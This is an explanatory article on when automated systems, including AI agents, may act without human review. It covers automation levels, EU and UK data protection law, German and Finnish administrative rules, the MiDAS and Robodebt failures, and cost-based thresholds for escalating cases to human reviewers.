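# When an autonomous system may act on its own conclusions without human review

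## What it means to act on a settled conclusion

Once an automated system has reached a conclusion about a case, such as a benefit claim or an incoming missile, it can either hand the case to a person, which is *escalation*, or treat the matter as closed and act. A *settled conclusion* is one that the system has marked as needing no human check before action. *Automatic action* means carrying out a settled conclusion before any person has looked at that case.

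The practice is older than current AI. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch noted that many countries already had defensive weapons that respond automatically to incoming munitions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, says that organisations increasingly rely on automated decisions about social benefits, recruitment and credit. Some of these systems, it says, use machine learning, and others only follow fixed rules. The newest examples are AI agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. According to *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), autonomous agents take over most routine decisions, while people handle exceptions, high-risk situations and cases that require an understanding of context.

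### Four parts that can fail separately

Suppose a hypothetical service that renews prescriptions receives 100,000 requests a year. A pharmacist's review of one request costs $5, and a wrong renewal does $2,000 of harm on average. Reviewing every request would cost $500,000 a year, and one wrong renewal would cost as much as 400 reviews.

A patient asks an automated prescription service for another three months' supply of blood pressure tablets. The service reads her record and concludes that it should renew the prescription at the same dose. It estimates that this conclusion is likely enough to be right, labels the case settled, and sends the order without a pharmacist's review. Acting on a settled conclusion therefore involves four things, any of which can go wrong even if the others don't: the conclusion, the label, the action and the decision to skip review.

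A conclusion can be wrong even when its confidence label is accurate. If the service rates a thousand requests as 99% certain and ten turn out wrong, the label was accurate, but ten patients still have the wrong tablets. A conclusion can also be right when the label is unjustified. Suppose the patient's latest kidney test is in a hospital record that the service cannot read, and the service still rates the renewal 99.9% certain. If her kidneys are fine, the renewal is right and nobody notices that the service had no grounds for that rating. It will then give the same rating to the next patient, whose kidneys are failing.

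A system can reach the right conclusion and still act on it wrongly. A prescription renewal service may correctly decide on 10 mg but send the order twice, or send it to a pharmacy the patient left last year. Testing the accuracy of its conclusions would not reveal either error. Skipping human review can be a mistake even when the conclusion and the action are both correct. If the patient's message mentions that she has felt unsteady on the stairs, the renewal is still correct, but a pharmacist who read the message would phone her.

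Of the four parts, the label deserves the most suspicion because the system applies it to its own work. One flawed assumption the EDPS finds in organisations is that a system will hand over control when a case is unusual. Systems often cannot assess their own limits, and even one that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody built a way for it to escalate the case. The regulator also cites a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. A system that has not detected the truck at all produces no low confidence estimate that could trigger a handover.

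Five quantities describe how well the "settled" label works. The *threshold* is the lowest estimated probability of being right at which the system acts instead of escalating. An operator can calculate it from the effort a review takes and the harm a mistake would do. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, 99% of the conclusions rated 99% certain are right. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that the system labels settled, and the *error rate among settled cases* is the share of those that are wrong. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong conclusions that a reviewer, human or machine, stops.

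Suppose the renewal service settles 80,000 of its 100,000 requests and gets 80 of those wrong. Coverage is 80% and the error rate among settled cases is 0.1%. The service has saved $400,000 in reviews and caused $160,000 of harm. But pharmacists would have missed some of the 80 mistakes. If they would have caught 60, a catch rate of 75%, then skipping the review accounts for 60 wrong renewals and $120,000 of harm, and the other 20 would have happened anyway. Automatic action should be compared with the review that people would actually have carried out, which may be much worse than the review the organisation's policy requires.

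### From a person deciding to nobody knowing

Automatic action is one arrangement among several, and the usual way of ranking them comes from work on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people on the surface could control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later textbook, the levels were a response to the popular notion at the time that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but according to the textbook, the 1978 report was never intended to provide it.

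*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the version of the scale that most people now cite. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At levels 7 to 9 it acts without waiting for the person, whom it always informs afterwards at level 7, informs only on request at level 8, and informs only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

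For someone granting a permission, five arrangements are enough.

| Arrangement | Level | If nobody responds | Usual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides | 1–4 | Nothing happens | In the loop |
| A person approves | 5 | Nothing happens | In the loop |
| A person can veto within a time limit | 6 | The system acts | On the loop |
| The system tells a person afterwards | 7 | The system has already acted | On or out of the loop, depending on the author |
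| The system tells nobody, or only some people on some occasions | 8–10 | The system has already acted | Out of the loop |

The third column matters most. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the scale doesn't mark a difference in kind between levels 5 and 6. Under an approval requirement, no output takes effect until a person approves it. Under a veto window, the process runs by default, though a person can stop or redirect it. If the pharmacist in the renewal service falls ill, requests wait in a queue under an approval rule, but under a veto rule every renewal goes out unread. When the window closes on a request that nobody has opened, the service has acted automatically, even if the policy document calls it something else.

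The timing of review matters too. *Prior review* means that a person checks the case before the action takes effect, and *retrospective review* means that a person checks it afterward. If the service holds its renewals overnight and releases them only after a pharmacist has checked the batch, that is prior review, however long it takes. Baum and Laux draw the same distinction, based on whether a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. A weekly audit of orders already sent is retrospective review. It cannot stop those orders, but it can correct the rules for next month's patients and may lead the service to call this month's patients to apologize.

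Baum and Laux add a form of control in which people do not review individual cases. Instead, they set the boundaries beforehand, watch how the system behaves within them, and revise them. This closely matches the position of anyone who permits automatic action. They choose the threshold and the kinds of case, and after that they influence single decisions only through those choices. Baum and Laux require that the people in charge be able to revisit the constraints while the system is in use. They treat a constraint that nobody can change later as part of the design rather than as human control of a running system.

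A system rarely has the same level of automation throughout. Parasuraman and colleagues separated four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and allowed each its own level. The renewal service could collect and analyse records with no human involvement and still wait for a pharmacist before sending the order. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm a lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents on language models, describes autonomy as a setting that an operator can adjust for each task and tool. A permission should therefore name the kinds of action it covers, because "the system may act on its own" is too broad to grant or refuse.

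### In, on and out of the loop

The terms in the table's last column became common in the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch defined a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and fires under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and fires without human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) records much the same usage in current American military debate, with "off the loop" as a synonym for "out of the loop". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) applies the terms to automated decisions in general.

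Beyond that, the sources disagree about what counts as a human in the loop. For Baum and Laux, a mandatory yes-or-no sign-off puts a person in the loop, however routine the signature, because nothing happens without it. Chiodo and colleagues look instead at how much the person can change. If a route planner presents one route for the driver to accept or reject, they call this "trivial monitoring" and place it with human-on-the-loop arrangements, because the driver can only stop the computation. The driver contributes more by choosing among several routes, and more again by working with the planner from the start. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* departs further from common usage. It uses "human in the loop" to mean that the AI drives the decisions and people intervene selectively, and "AI in the loop" to mean that people decide and the AI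 assists. A supplier could therefore promise a human in the loop in good faith and deliver a system that acts automatically on most of its cases, so a buyer learns more by asking what the system does when the human does nothing.

If people approve an agent's actions only as a matter of form, the agent has more autonomy than the policy states, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user. The user is an approver at the fourth level, consulted when the agent is in a risky or failed state and for consequential actions. The user is an observer at the fifth level, with activity logs and an emergency off switch. The paper lists how to prevent meaningless approvals as an open question about the approver's role. Human Rights Watch had earlier faced the same problem with weapons, and classified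 a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervision was too limited to matter.

One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume the system is operating autonomously and to design the oversight accordingly. Reviewers also have an interest in this, because they may take the blame for a faulty system and so allow it to stay in use. Chiodo and colleagues borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position.

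Agents on the market mix these arrangements. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes three common patterns. The agent may pause for approval before each consequential action, or it may act and then show its results for inspection before committing them or continuing. It may also run by itself until it meets a warning sign, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or confidence below a threshold. An agent of the third type acts on settled conclusions whenever no warning sign appears.

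### The arguments on each side

Supporters of automatic action argue that some actions lose their value while a person reads the file. An organisation with 100,000 requests may also lack the staff to read them all, or may prefer that its experts spend their time on the difficult ones. Supporters point out that human review is often weak, so an organisation may lose little by dropping it. They also claim that a system is more consistent because it can apply one standard to every case, while legal scholars quoted by the EDPS have warned that human bias can undermine consistency.

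Opponents reply that a system can be overconfident, and that its own label for its work is poor evidence that the work is sound. They also fear that a system will repeat the same error at scale, as when the British exams regulator Ofqual standardised grades by algorithm in 2020 and, according to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Some harms are irreversible, so reviewing a decision afterwards cannot repair them. Finally, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Human Rights Watch found it hard, and arguably unfair, to hold a commander, programmer or manufacturer liable for an autonomous weapon's actions, and pointless to punish the weapon.

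How much each argument weighs depends on the use. In its checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) asks for oversight in proportion to risk, with formal and fail-safe procedures where the risk to people is high and possibly lighter ones where it is low. That principle leaves most of the decision open. Someone who has to permit automatic action, or judge later whether it was right to permit it, needs to know for which kinds of case the system may act and above what threshold. They also need to know who the *certifier* is, meaning the person or body that vouches for the settled label as reliable enough for automatic action, and what that certifier stands to gain. Finally, they need to know the limits on the permission. For the renewal service, these would be how many orders may go out before somebody looks, how many of those the service could still recall, and who can switch the permission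 off.

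## Ruling out decisions that must stay with a person

Some decisions must stay with a person, however accurate the machine is. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Most exclusions are more ordinary and come from data protection, administrative and insurance law. Anyone asked to permit automatic action should check for these exclusions first, because no threshold or test result can justify automatic action in a case that the law reserves for a person.

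### Article 22 of the GDPR

The broadest exclusion is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated this as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if nobody complains, although the wording suggests a right that people have to claim.

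The GDPR's prohibition applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

The word "solely" in Article 22 causes the most trouble in practice. The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines revised in 2018 that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough. A pharmacist who approves 400 renewals an hour has nine seconds for each. Article 22 would probably still apply to the renewal service, even though every order carries her name.

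An organisation may still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person concerned, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising such decisions must guarantee the same rights.

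The exceptions in these provisions permit automatic action and require human review only afterwards, if the person asks for it. This works tolerably well for a refused loan, because the applicant knows about the refusal and has a reason to object, but it does little for a patient who has received the wrong tablets and assumes they are correct.

Even where an exception applies, Article 22 allows a decision based on health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both require safeguards. The 2018 guidelines count decisions about access to health services among those with significant effects, so a refused renewal would almost certainly qualify. It is less clear whether a renewal at the same dose would. A cautious operator in the EU would ask each patient for explicit consent and keep enough pharmacists to handle the patients who decline.

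### Scores that other people rely on

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had given it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. The agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

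If that was right, OQ had no right to an explanation from the agency, which had made no decision in the legal sense, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score had been calculated. The CJEU closed this gap by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was insufficient.

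Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, observed that it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and that the Court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave. The outcome therefore depends on how often the people who receive a score depart from it, which an organisation can measure. The judgment gives no figure. A lender whose staff overrule one score in five has a much better argument that the score is not itself the decision than a lender whose staff overrule one in a thousand.

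Suppose a software firm rates prescriptions as safe to renew, and the pharmacies that buy the ratings nearly always follow them. The firm may then legally be the one making the decisions, and would need its own exception. This reasoning applies less clearly when the same organisation produces the rating and signs off on the decision, since it can explain both. The question is then again whether its staff really decide.

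The Court held that a national law authorising automated decisions must require appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination, and that the GDPR's general principles still apply.

### The EU's proposed changes and Britain's new rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The article would state that automated decisions may be made where one of the three exceptions applies, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban.

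A second change would probably matter more. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is not "necessary" for a contract if the organisation could reach the same goal by less intrusive means. The Commission's text would apply the contract exception even if the decision could be made another way. A lender with enough staff to read every application could then automate its decisions. Supporters can argue that this would end an uncertainty that has deterred firms from harmless automation. The drawback is that having a competent person available to make the decision would no longer count against automating it.

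EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an assessment by a network of digital rights groups, reported that member states' first compromise had dropped the change to Article 22. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, amended the article again. It still worded the article as a right, but its explanatory text said that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could take it. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's bulletin of 24 November, the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, and talks can begin once the European Parliament has adopted its own. The original Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026, and an operator who counts on a wider contract exception is relying on a draft.

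The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. For most personal data, an organisation may now make significant decisions by machine if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions still largely apply to health data and other sensitive categories, so the renewal service would gain little from operating under UK law.

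The British act also addresses token human approval. It treats a decision as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in it. Anyone judging that must consider, among other things, how far the decision is reached by profiling, according to the copy of Article 22A published by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The more a decision relies on profiling, the harder it is to argue that a person was meaningfully involved.

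### Cases that leave nothing to decide

German administrative law limits automated decisions based on the kind of thinking they require, whereas data protection law looks at their effect on people. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice between outcomes once the facts are known, such as whether to order the demolition of a shed built without a permit. A margin of assessment is leeway in judging whether a standard has been met, such as whether a civil servant is suited to promotion.

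Finland adopted a similar rule in 2023. An authority may decide a matter automatically if it has determined in advance that nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. For example, an official could decide whether an applicant's illness qualifies, and a computer could then calculate the benefit and send the letter. The automatic part must follow processing rules that the authority has written in advance based on the applicable law, which largely rules out a system that learns its own criteria from past cases.

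Both laws imply that a conclusion is settled when the law allows only one correct answer. This definition has an important advantage over a confidence estimate because people draw the line before any case arrives, so the system does not assess its own work. It is also consistent with the purpose of discretion, which is to let an official respond to circumstances that the legislature did not foresee. A program that always gives the usual answer has not exercised discretion, even if most officials would have given the same answer.

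This definition is incomplete, however. When officials have no discretion, there is one correct answer for a given set of facts, but the system may not have the right facts. A law may fix child benefit to the cent, yet entitlement still depends on whether the child lives with the claimant, and the authority's records may be out of date. Someone also has to interpret the statute to turn it into code, and a programmer who misreads a clause causes the same mistake in every case to which it applies.

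The test also keeps many easy cases with people. Officials may have discretion to waive a late fee and in practice waive it for everyone who was in hospital. Automating those waivers would probably harm nobody, but the German rule forbids it unless the legislature or the authority first turns the practice into a fixed entitlement. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, because somebody has to write down the waiver rule and others can then examine it.

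German tax law has a way of dealing with the missing facts. A tax office may assess a return automatically unless there is reason for an official to handle it, such as the taxpayer having written something in a free-text field provided for that purpose. The taxpayer can therefore force an escalation, whatever the system's confidence. With a similar rule in the renewal service, the patient who mentioned feeling unsteady on the stairs would have reached a pharmacist.

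Renewing a prescription involves professional judgement, so the service could not pass the German or Finnish test for all its requests. It might pass for requests with the same drug, the same dose, a normal kidney result from the past six months and no message from the patient. Pharmacists would write that rule and handle every other request. The rule would still miss a newer kidney result in a hospital record that the service can't read. It is therefore best to treat "no discretion" as a condition for considering automatic action, and to check separately that the system has the facts on which the answer depends.

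### Oversight without a check of each case

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It does not require a person to approve every decision, though organisations sometimes cite the Act as a reason to do so. High-risk systems include many used for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. The people overseeing them must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

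Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people have these abilities. A team that watches 80,000 automatic renewals on a dashboard, reverses the wrong ones it finds and can halt the service might satisfy it without reviewing any renewal beforehand. The act requires prior review only where a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Legislators evidently chose not to require a check of each case elsewhere.

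Compliance with Article 14 therefore does not make an automatic decision lawful under Article 22 of the GDPR. An operator has to satisfy both, though only Article 22 is binding for now. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a separate amending law postponed them because the technical standards were not ready. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* records that law as adopted in June 2026. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) explains that systems touching on fundamental rights now have until 2 December 2027 and those embedded in regulated products until 2 August 2028.

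### Approvals and denials

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars a health insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, may do that. The law does not ban automatic approval, so an insurer can let software approve straightforward requests and escalate any that it would otherwise refuse.

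The difference comes from whom a mistake harms. When an insurer wrongly approves a scan, it pays for the scan, and it has both the records and the motive to find the error. When it wrongly denies one, the patient goes without or pays, and the insurer saves money. KFF, a health policy research organisation, has found that people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appeal fewer than 1% of denied claims, so an insurer that measured its error rate by successful appeals would conclude that its software almost never makes mistakes.

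Germany's Federal Data Protection Act of 2017 makes a similar distinction. It lets insurers decide claims automatically when they grant the customer's request, and sets conditions for doing so in most other cases.

Approvals are sometimes the riskier outcome to automate, as in the renewal service. A wrong approval puts the wrong tablets in a patient's hands, while a patient whose request is refused or delayed will usually telephone. A permission modelled on California's would let the service approve requests on its own, and each wrong approval causes $2,000 of harm. The reasoning behind California's rule still applies to the service. A person should decide when an error would fall on someone unlikely to notice or contest it.

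A licensed doctor's signature does not ensure that the doctor exercised professional judgment. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months with the help of a software system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. California's law specifies who must decide, but an insurer could formally comply with doctors who work at that speed.

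### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud in claims for unemployment benefit. A federal appeals court summarised the plaintiffs' allegations about the system in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). They alleged that MiDAS compared what claimants reported with employers' records and other data, and that it sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a period, so that someone who had worked for only part of it seemed to have had income in weeks without any.

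When there was a discrepancy, MiDAS posted a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. One question was whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information to obtain benefits. Many recipients had stopped claiming long before and no longer checked their accounts. If a claimant did not reply, the system recorded a finding of fraud.

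The consequences also followed without human review. Claimants had to repay the benefits, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest. The agency then collected the money by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed the fraud findings, and the journalist Robert Charette reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. MiDAS had made 40,195 of the findings without human involvement, and 85% of those, or about 34,000, were wrong. Another 22,589 findings had involved some human participation, and 44% of those were wrong.

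The error rate was 44% with staff involvement and 85% without it. This suggests that individual review helped but doesn't prove it, because the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, and staff may have handled clearer cases. An error rate of 44% is also far too high for accusations of fraud, so the involvement of Michigan's staff was not an adequate safeguard. A reviewer who looked only at the file would have had the same evidence as the system, a discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire. To do better, she would have had to phone the claimant or the employer.

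The fraud findings were also legally flawed, because fraud requires intent, and silence is poor evidence of intent when the person may never have seen the question. The German test alone might not have excluded these cases, because whether someone lied is a question of fact, not discretion. The Finnish test works better here, since it is hard to see how an authority could find in advance that judging a person's honesty never needs case-by-case consideration. MiDAS could lawfully have flagged the discrepancy, but a person who had investigated it should have decided whether it was fraud.

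Correcting the errors took years. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, about two years after the launch, and by 2017 had completed its review and refunded roughly $21 million. A class action begun in 2015 ended in a further $20 million settlement, which a court finally approved in January 2024. Long before then, some people had lost their wages, and others their credit or their homes.

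### Robodebt and the unlawful average

Australia's scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, known as Robodebt, went wrong at an earlier point. From 2016 the government compared annual incomes in tax records with the incomes recipients had declared each fortnight. When the figures did not match, it asked the recipient to explain. If the recipient did not supply payslips or bank records, the system divided the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

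In a simplified example with invented benefit rates, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or $26,000. She then loses her job and claims $550 a fortnight for the second half, correctly declaring no income. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150 a fortnight. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over the whole year, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work. At that income she would have been entitled to only $125, so the system calculates an overpayment of $425 a fortnight, or $5,525 over the 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

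The error is in inferring fortnightly income from an annual total, not in the arithmetic or the tax record. The inference is valid only for people whose earnings were steady, and many people claim benefits because their earnings were unsteady.

Averaging also had no legal basis. Entitlement depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight, and an average is not evidence of that. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was invalid. It announced in 2020 that it would refund about $720 million. In 2021, the judge who approved a settlement put the total unlawfully claimed at about $1.76 billion, from some 433,000 people. The government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation in 2025.

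A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The proposal ministers relied on when they approved the scheme in 2015 nevertheless said that no change in the law was needed.

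Individual review could have protected some people, but only if the reviewers had been free to look for better evidence. Reviewers catch departures from a rule far more readily than faults in the rule. An officer who obtained the woman's payslips would have seen at once that she had no income while on benefits, but officers instructed to average annual income would have repeated the calculation, signed it and caught none of the errors.

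In Australia, people who disputed their debts could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and from March 2017 some of its members ruled that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the government went on averaging other people's income for more than two years. It did not challenge the rulings in court, where a judgment might have bound it in every case.

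Checking the rule before launch would have taken far less work than checking every file. One lawyer could have found the fault by reading the Social Security Act, and the department's own lawyers did find it in 2014. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent expert scrutiny, so that raising such a fault would no longer depend on the department alone.

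## Setting the point at which the system acts instead of asking

Once the law permits automatic action for a kind of case, the operator has to decide how certain the system must be before it acts. The operator should base this threshold on the expected harm from a wrong action and the cost of a review, not pick a round number such as 95%. A renewal service that acted at 95% certainty would cause $100 of expected harm to avoid a $5 review.

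### Comparing the cost of asking with the cost of a mistake

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a threshold from two costs. Escalating a case costs c_l, the reviewer's labour, whether or not the system was right. Acting costs nothing if the conclusion is right and c_w if it is wrong. If p is the probability that the system is right, acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. The system should act when that is no more than c_l, which means when

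p ≥ 1 − c_l/c_w

For the renewal service, where a review costs $5 and a mistake costs $2,000, the threshold is 1 − 5/2,000, or 99.75%. Acting on a request rated 99.9% has an expected cost of $2, so a $5 review isn't worth it. At 99%, the expected cost is $20, so a pharmacist should review the request. If a mistake cost only four times as much as a review, the threshold would be 75%.

The threshold applies to each case, and a system can meet it on average even when some cases fall far below it. In the earlier example, only 80 of the service's 80,000 settled conclusions were wrong. Suppose 16 errors came from 79,000 routine requests and 64 from 1,000 requests by patients who had just left hospital. Reviewing those 1,000 requests would cost $5,000 and could prevent up to $128,000 of harm.

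A second theorem in the paper concerns a system whose estimates are all too high or too low by the same amount. If the renewal service overrates every request by half a percentage point, a request it rates at 99.75% really has a 99.25% chance of being right. The service's effective threshold is therefore half a percentage point lower than the one the operator intended. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction, provided that some cases fall between the intended and effective thresholds.

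Overconfidence can cost more than underconfidence. Underconfidence wastes at most $5 per request, the price of an unnecessary review, even if the service underrates its confidence by a quarter of a percentage point on every request and so escalates all those with any chance of being wrong. Each percentage point of overconfidence adds $20 to the expected harm of the least certain requests on which the service acts. An operator who doesn't know whether the service is overconfident or underconfident should therefore err toward a high threshold, as long as the reviewers can handle the extra cases.

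Real biases are rarely constant, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found both overconfidence and underconfidence among the language models they tested. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) studied small language models that can hand a task to a larger one and concluded that better calibration reduces costs more than a cleverer decision rule does.

### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

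DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the right answer as whatever the human prefers, so in their model escalating to a human always produces the right answer. That definition suits a system that recommends films, but it doesn't suit one that recommends drug doses, because a pharmacist can approve a dose that harms the patient.

The extension that follows is this text's own, not theirs. Let d be the reviewer's catch rate. Escalating then costs c_l plus the harm from mistakes that the reviewer misses, which is (1 − p) × (1 − d) × c_w. Acting still costs (1 − p) × c_w. The benefit of review is the harm the reviewer would have stopped, (1 − p) × d × c_w, and the system should act when that is no more than c_l:

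p ≥ 1 − c_l/(d × c_w)

If the reviewer catches every mistake, this is the same as the original formula. If pharmacists catch half of the mistakes, the renewal service's threshold falls to 99.5%. Researchers have measured a catch rate of 13.6% for human review, which would lower the threshold to about 98.2%. If pharmacists caught fewer than one mistake in 400, a review would never be worth its $5 cost, however unsure the system was.

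The reviewers' catch rate should come from cases near the threshold. A pharmacist may stop nearly every tenfold overdose and still miss most subtle drug interactions, and the mistakes a system makes when it is confident are probably more often subtle.

Reviewers also reject some correct conclusions. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an earlier analysis in NASA's archive, gives a criterion for choosing between a person and a machine that requires the miss and false-alarm rates of each. Suppose pharmacists catch every mistake but wrongly refuse 1% of correct renewals, and each wrong refusal costs the patient $100. These refusals add about $1 to the average cost of a review, which lowers the threshold from 99.75% to 99.7%.

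A reviewer's accuracy can change within a single shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases that they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues therefore trained a system to estimate the reviewer's current reliability from recent results, and to escalate only when the reviewer was likely to do better than the system. It outperformed a rule that ignored time, although the reviewers in these tests were simulated.

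*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's accuracy as depending on how many cases they have already handled. If the renewal service raises its threshold as a precaution and doubles the pharmacists' queue, their catch rate may therefore drop. An operator should estimate d at the workload the new threshold would create.

The catch-rate formula applies when a reviewer checks the system's answer. Shaikh gives another formula for a reviewer who starts afresh and is right with probability q, regardless of what the system concluded. Under this formula, the system should act when p is at least q − c_l/c_w. If pharmacists working from the record alone are right 99.5% of the time, the threshold is 99.25%. If the system is 99.9% certain of its answer to a request, replacing that answer with the pharmacists' would add errors as well as cost.

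### A weak reviewer is a problem to fix

A lower catch rate lowers the threshold, so the system can act automatically more often when reviewers perform worse. Operators should be wary of this result, because the formula treats the catch rate as fixed even though operators can change it.

If the system is 98.5% certain about each of 10,000 renewal requests, acting on all of them would cause 150 wrong renewals and $300,000 of harm. Human review would cost $50,000, and if reviewers caught 13.6% of the errors, $259,200 of harm would remain. The total of $309,200 is slightly more than the cost of acting without review. But if the operator could raise the catch rate to 75%, the total would fall to $125,000. Even if the better review took three times as long, the total would be $225,000, still much less than the cost of acting without review.

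Until the operator fixes the review, a low catch rate is still a good reason to let the system act more often without asking, because a review that stops almost nothing mainly keeps patients waiting. Anyone asked to permit this should find out why the rate is low. If pharmacists miss mistakes because they have nine seconds per request or cannot open the hospital record, they need more time or access to the record, which an operator who wants to automate has little reason to provide.

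### Adding the cost of delay

Waiting can do harm too. A second extension, again not from the paper, adds the average harm from waiting, c_t, to the cost of the review:

p ≥ 1 − (c_l + c_t)/(d × c_w)

Suppose that waiting for a pharmacist costs patients $3 on average, mostly through missed doses.

| Catch rate | Threshold if waiting does no harm | Threshold if waiting costs $3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.75% | 99.60% |
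| 75% | 99.67% | 99.47% |
| 50% | 99.50% | 99.20% |
| 13.6% | 98.16% | 97.06% |

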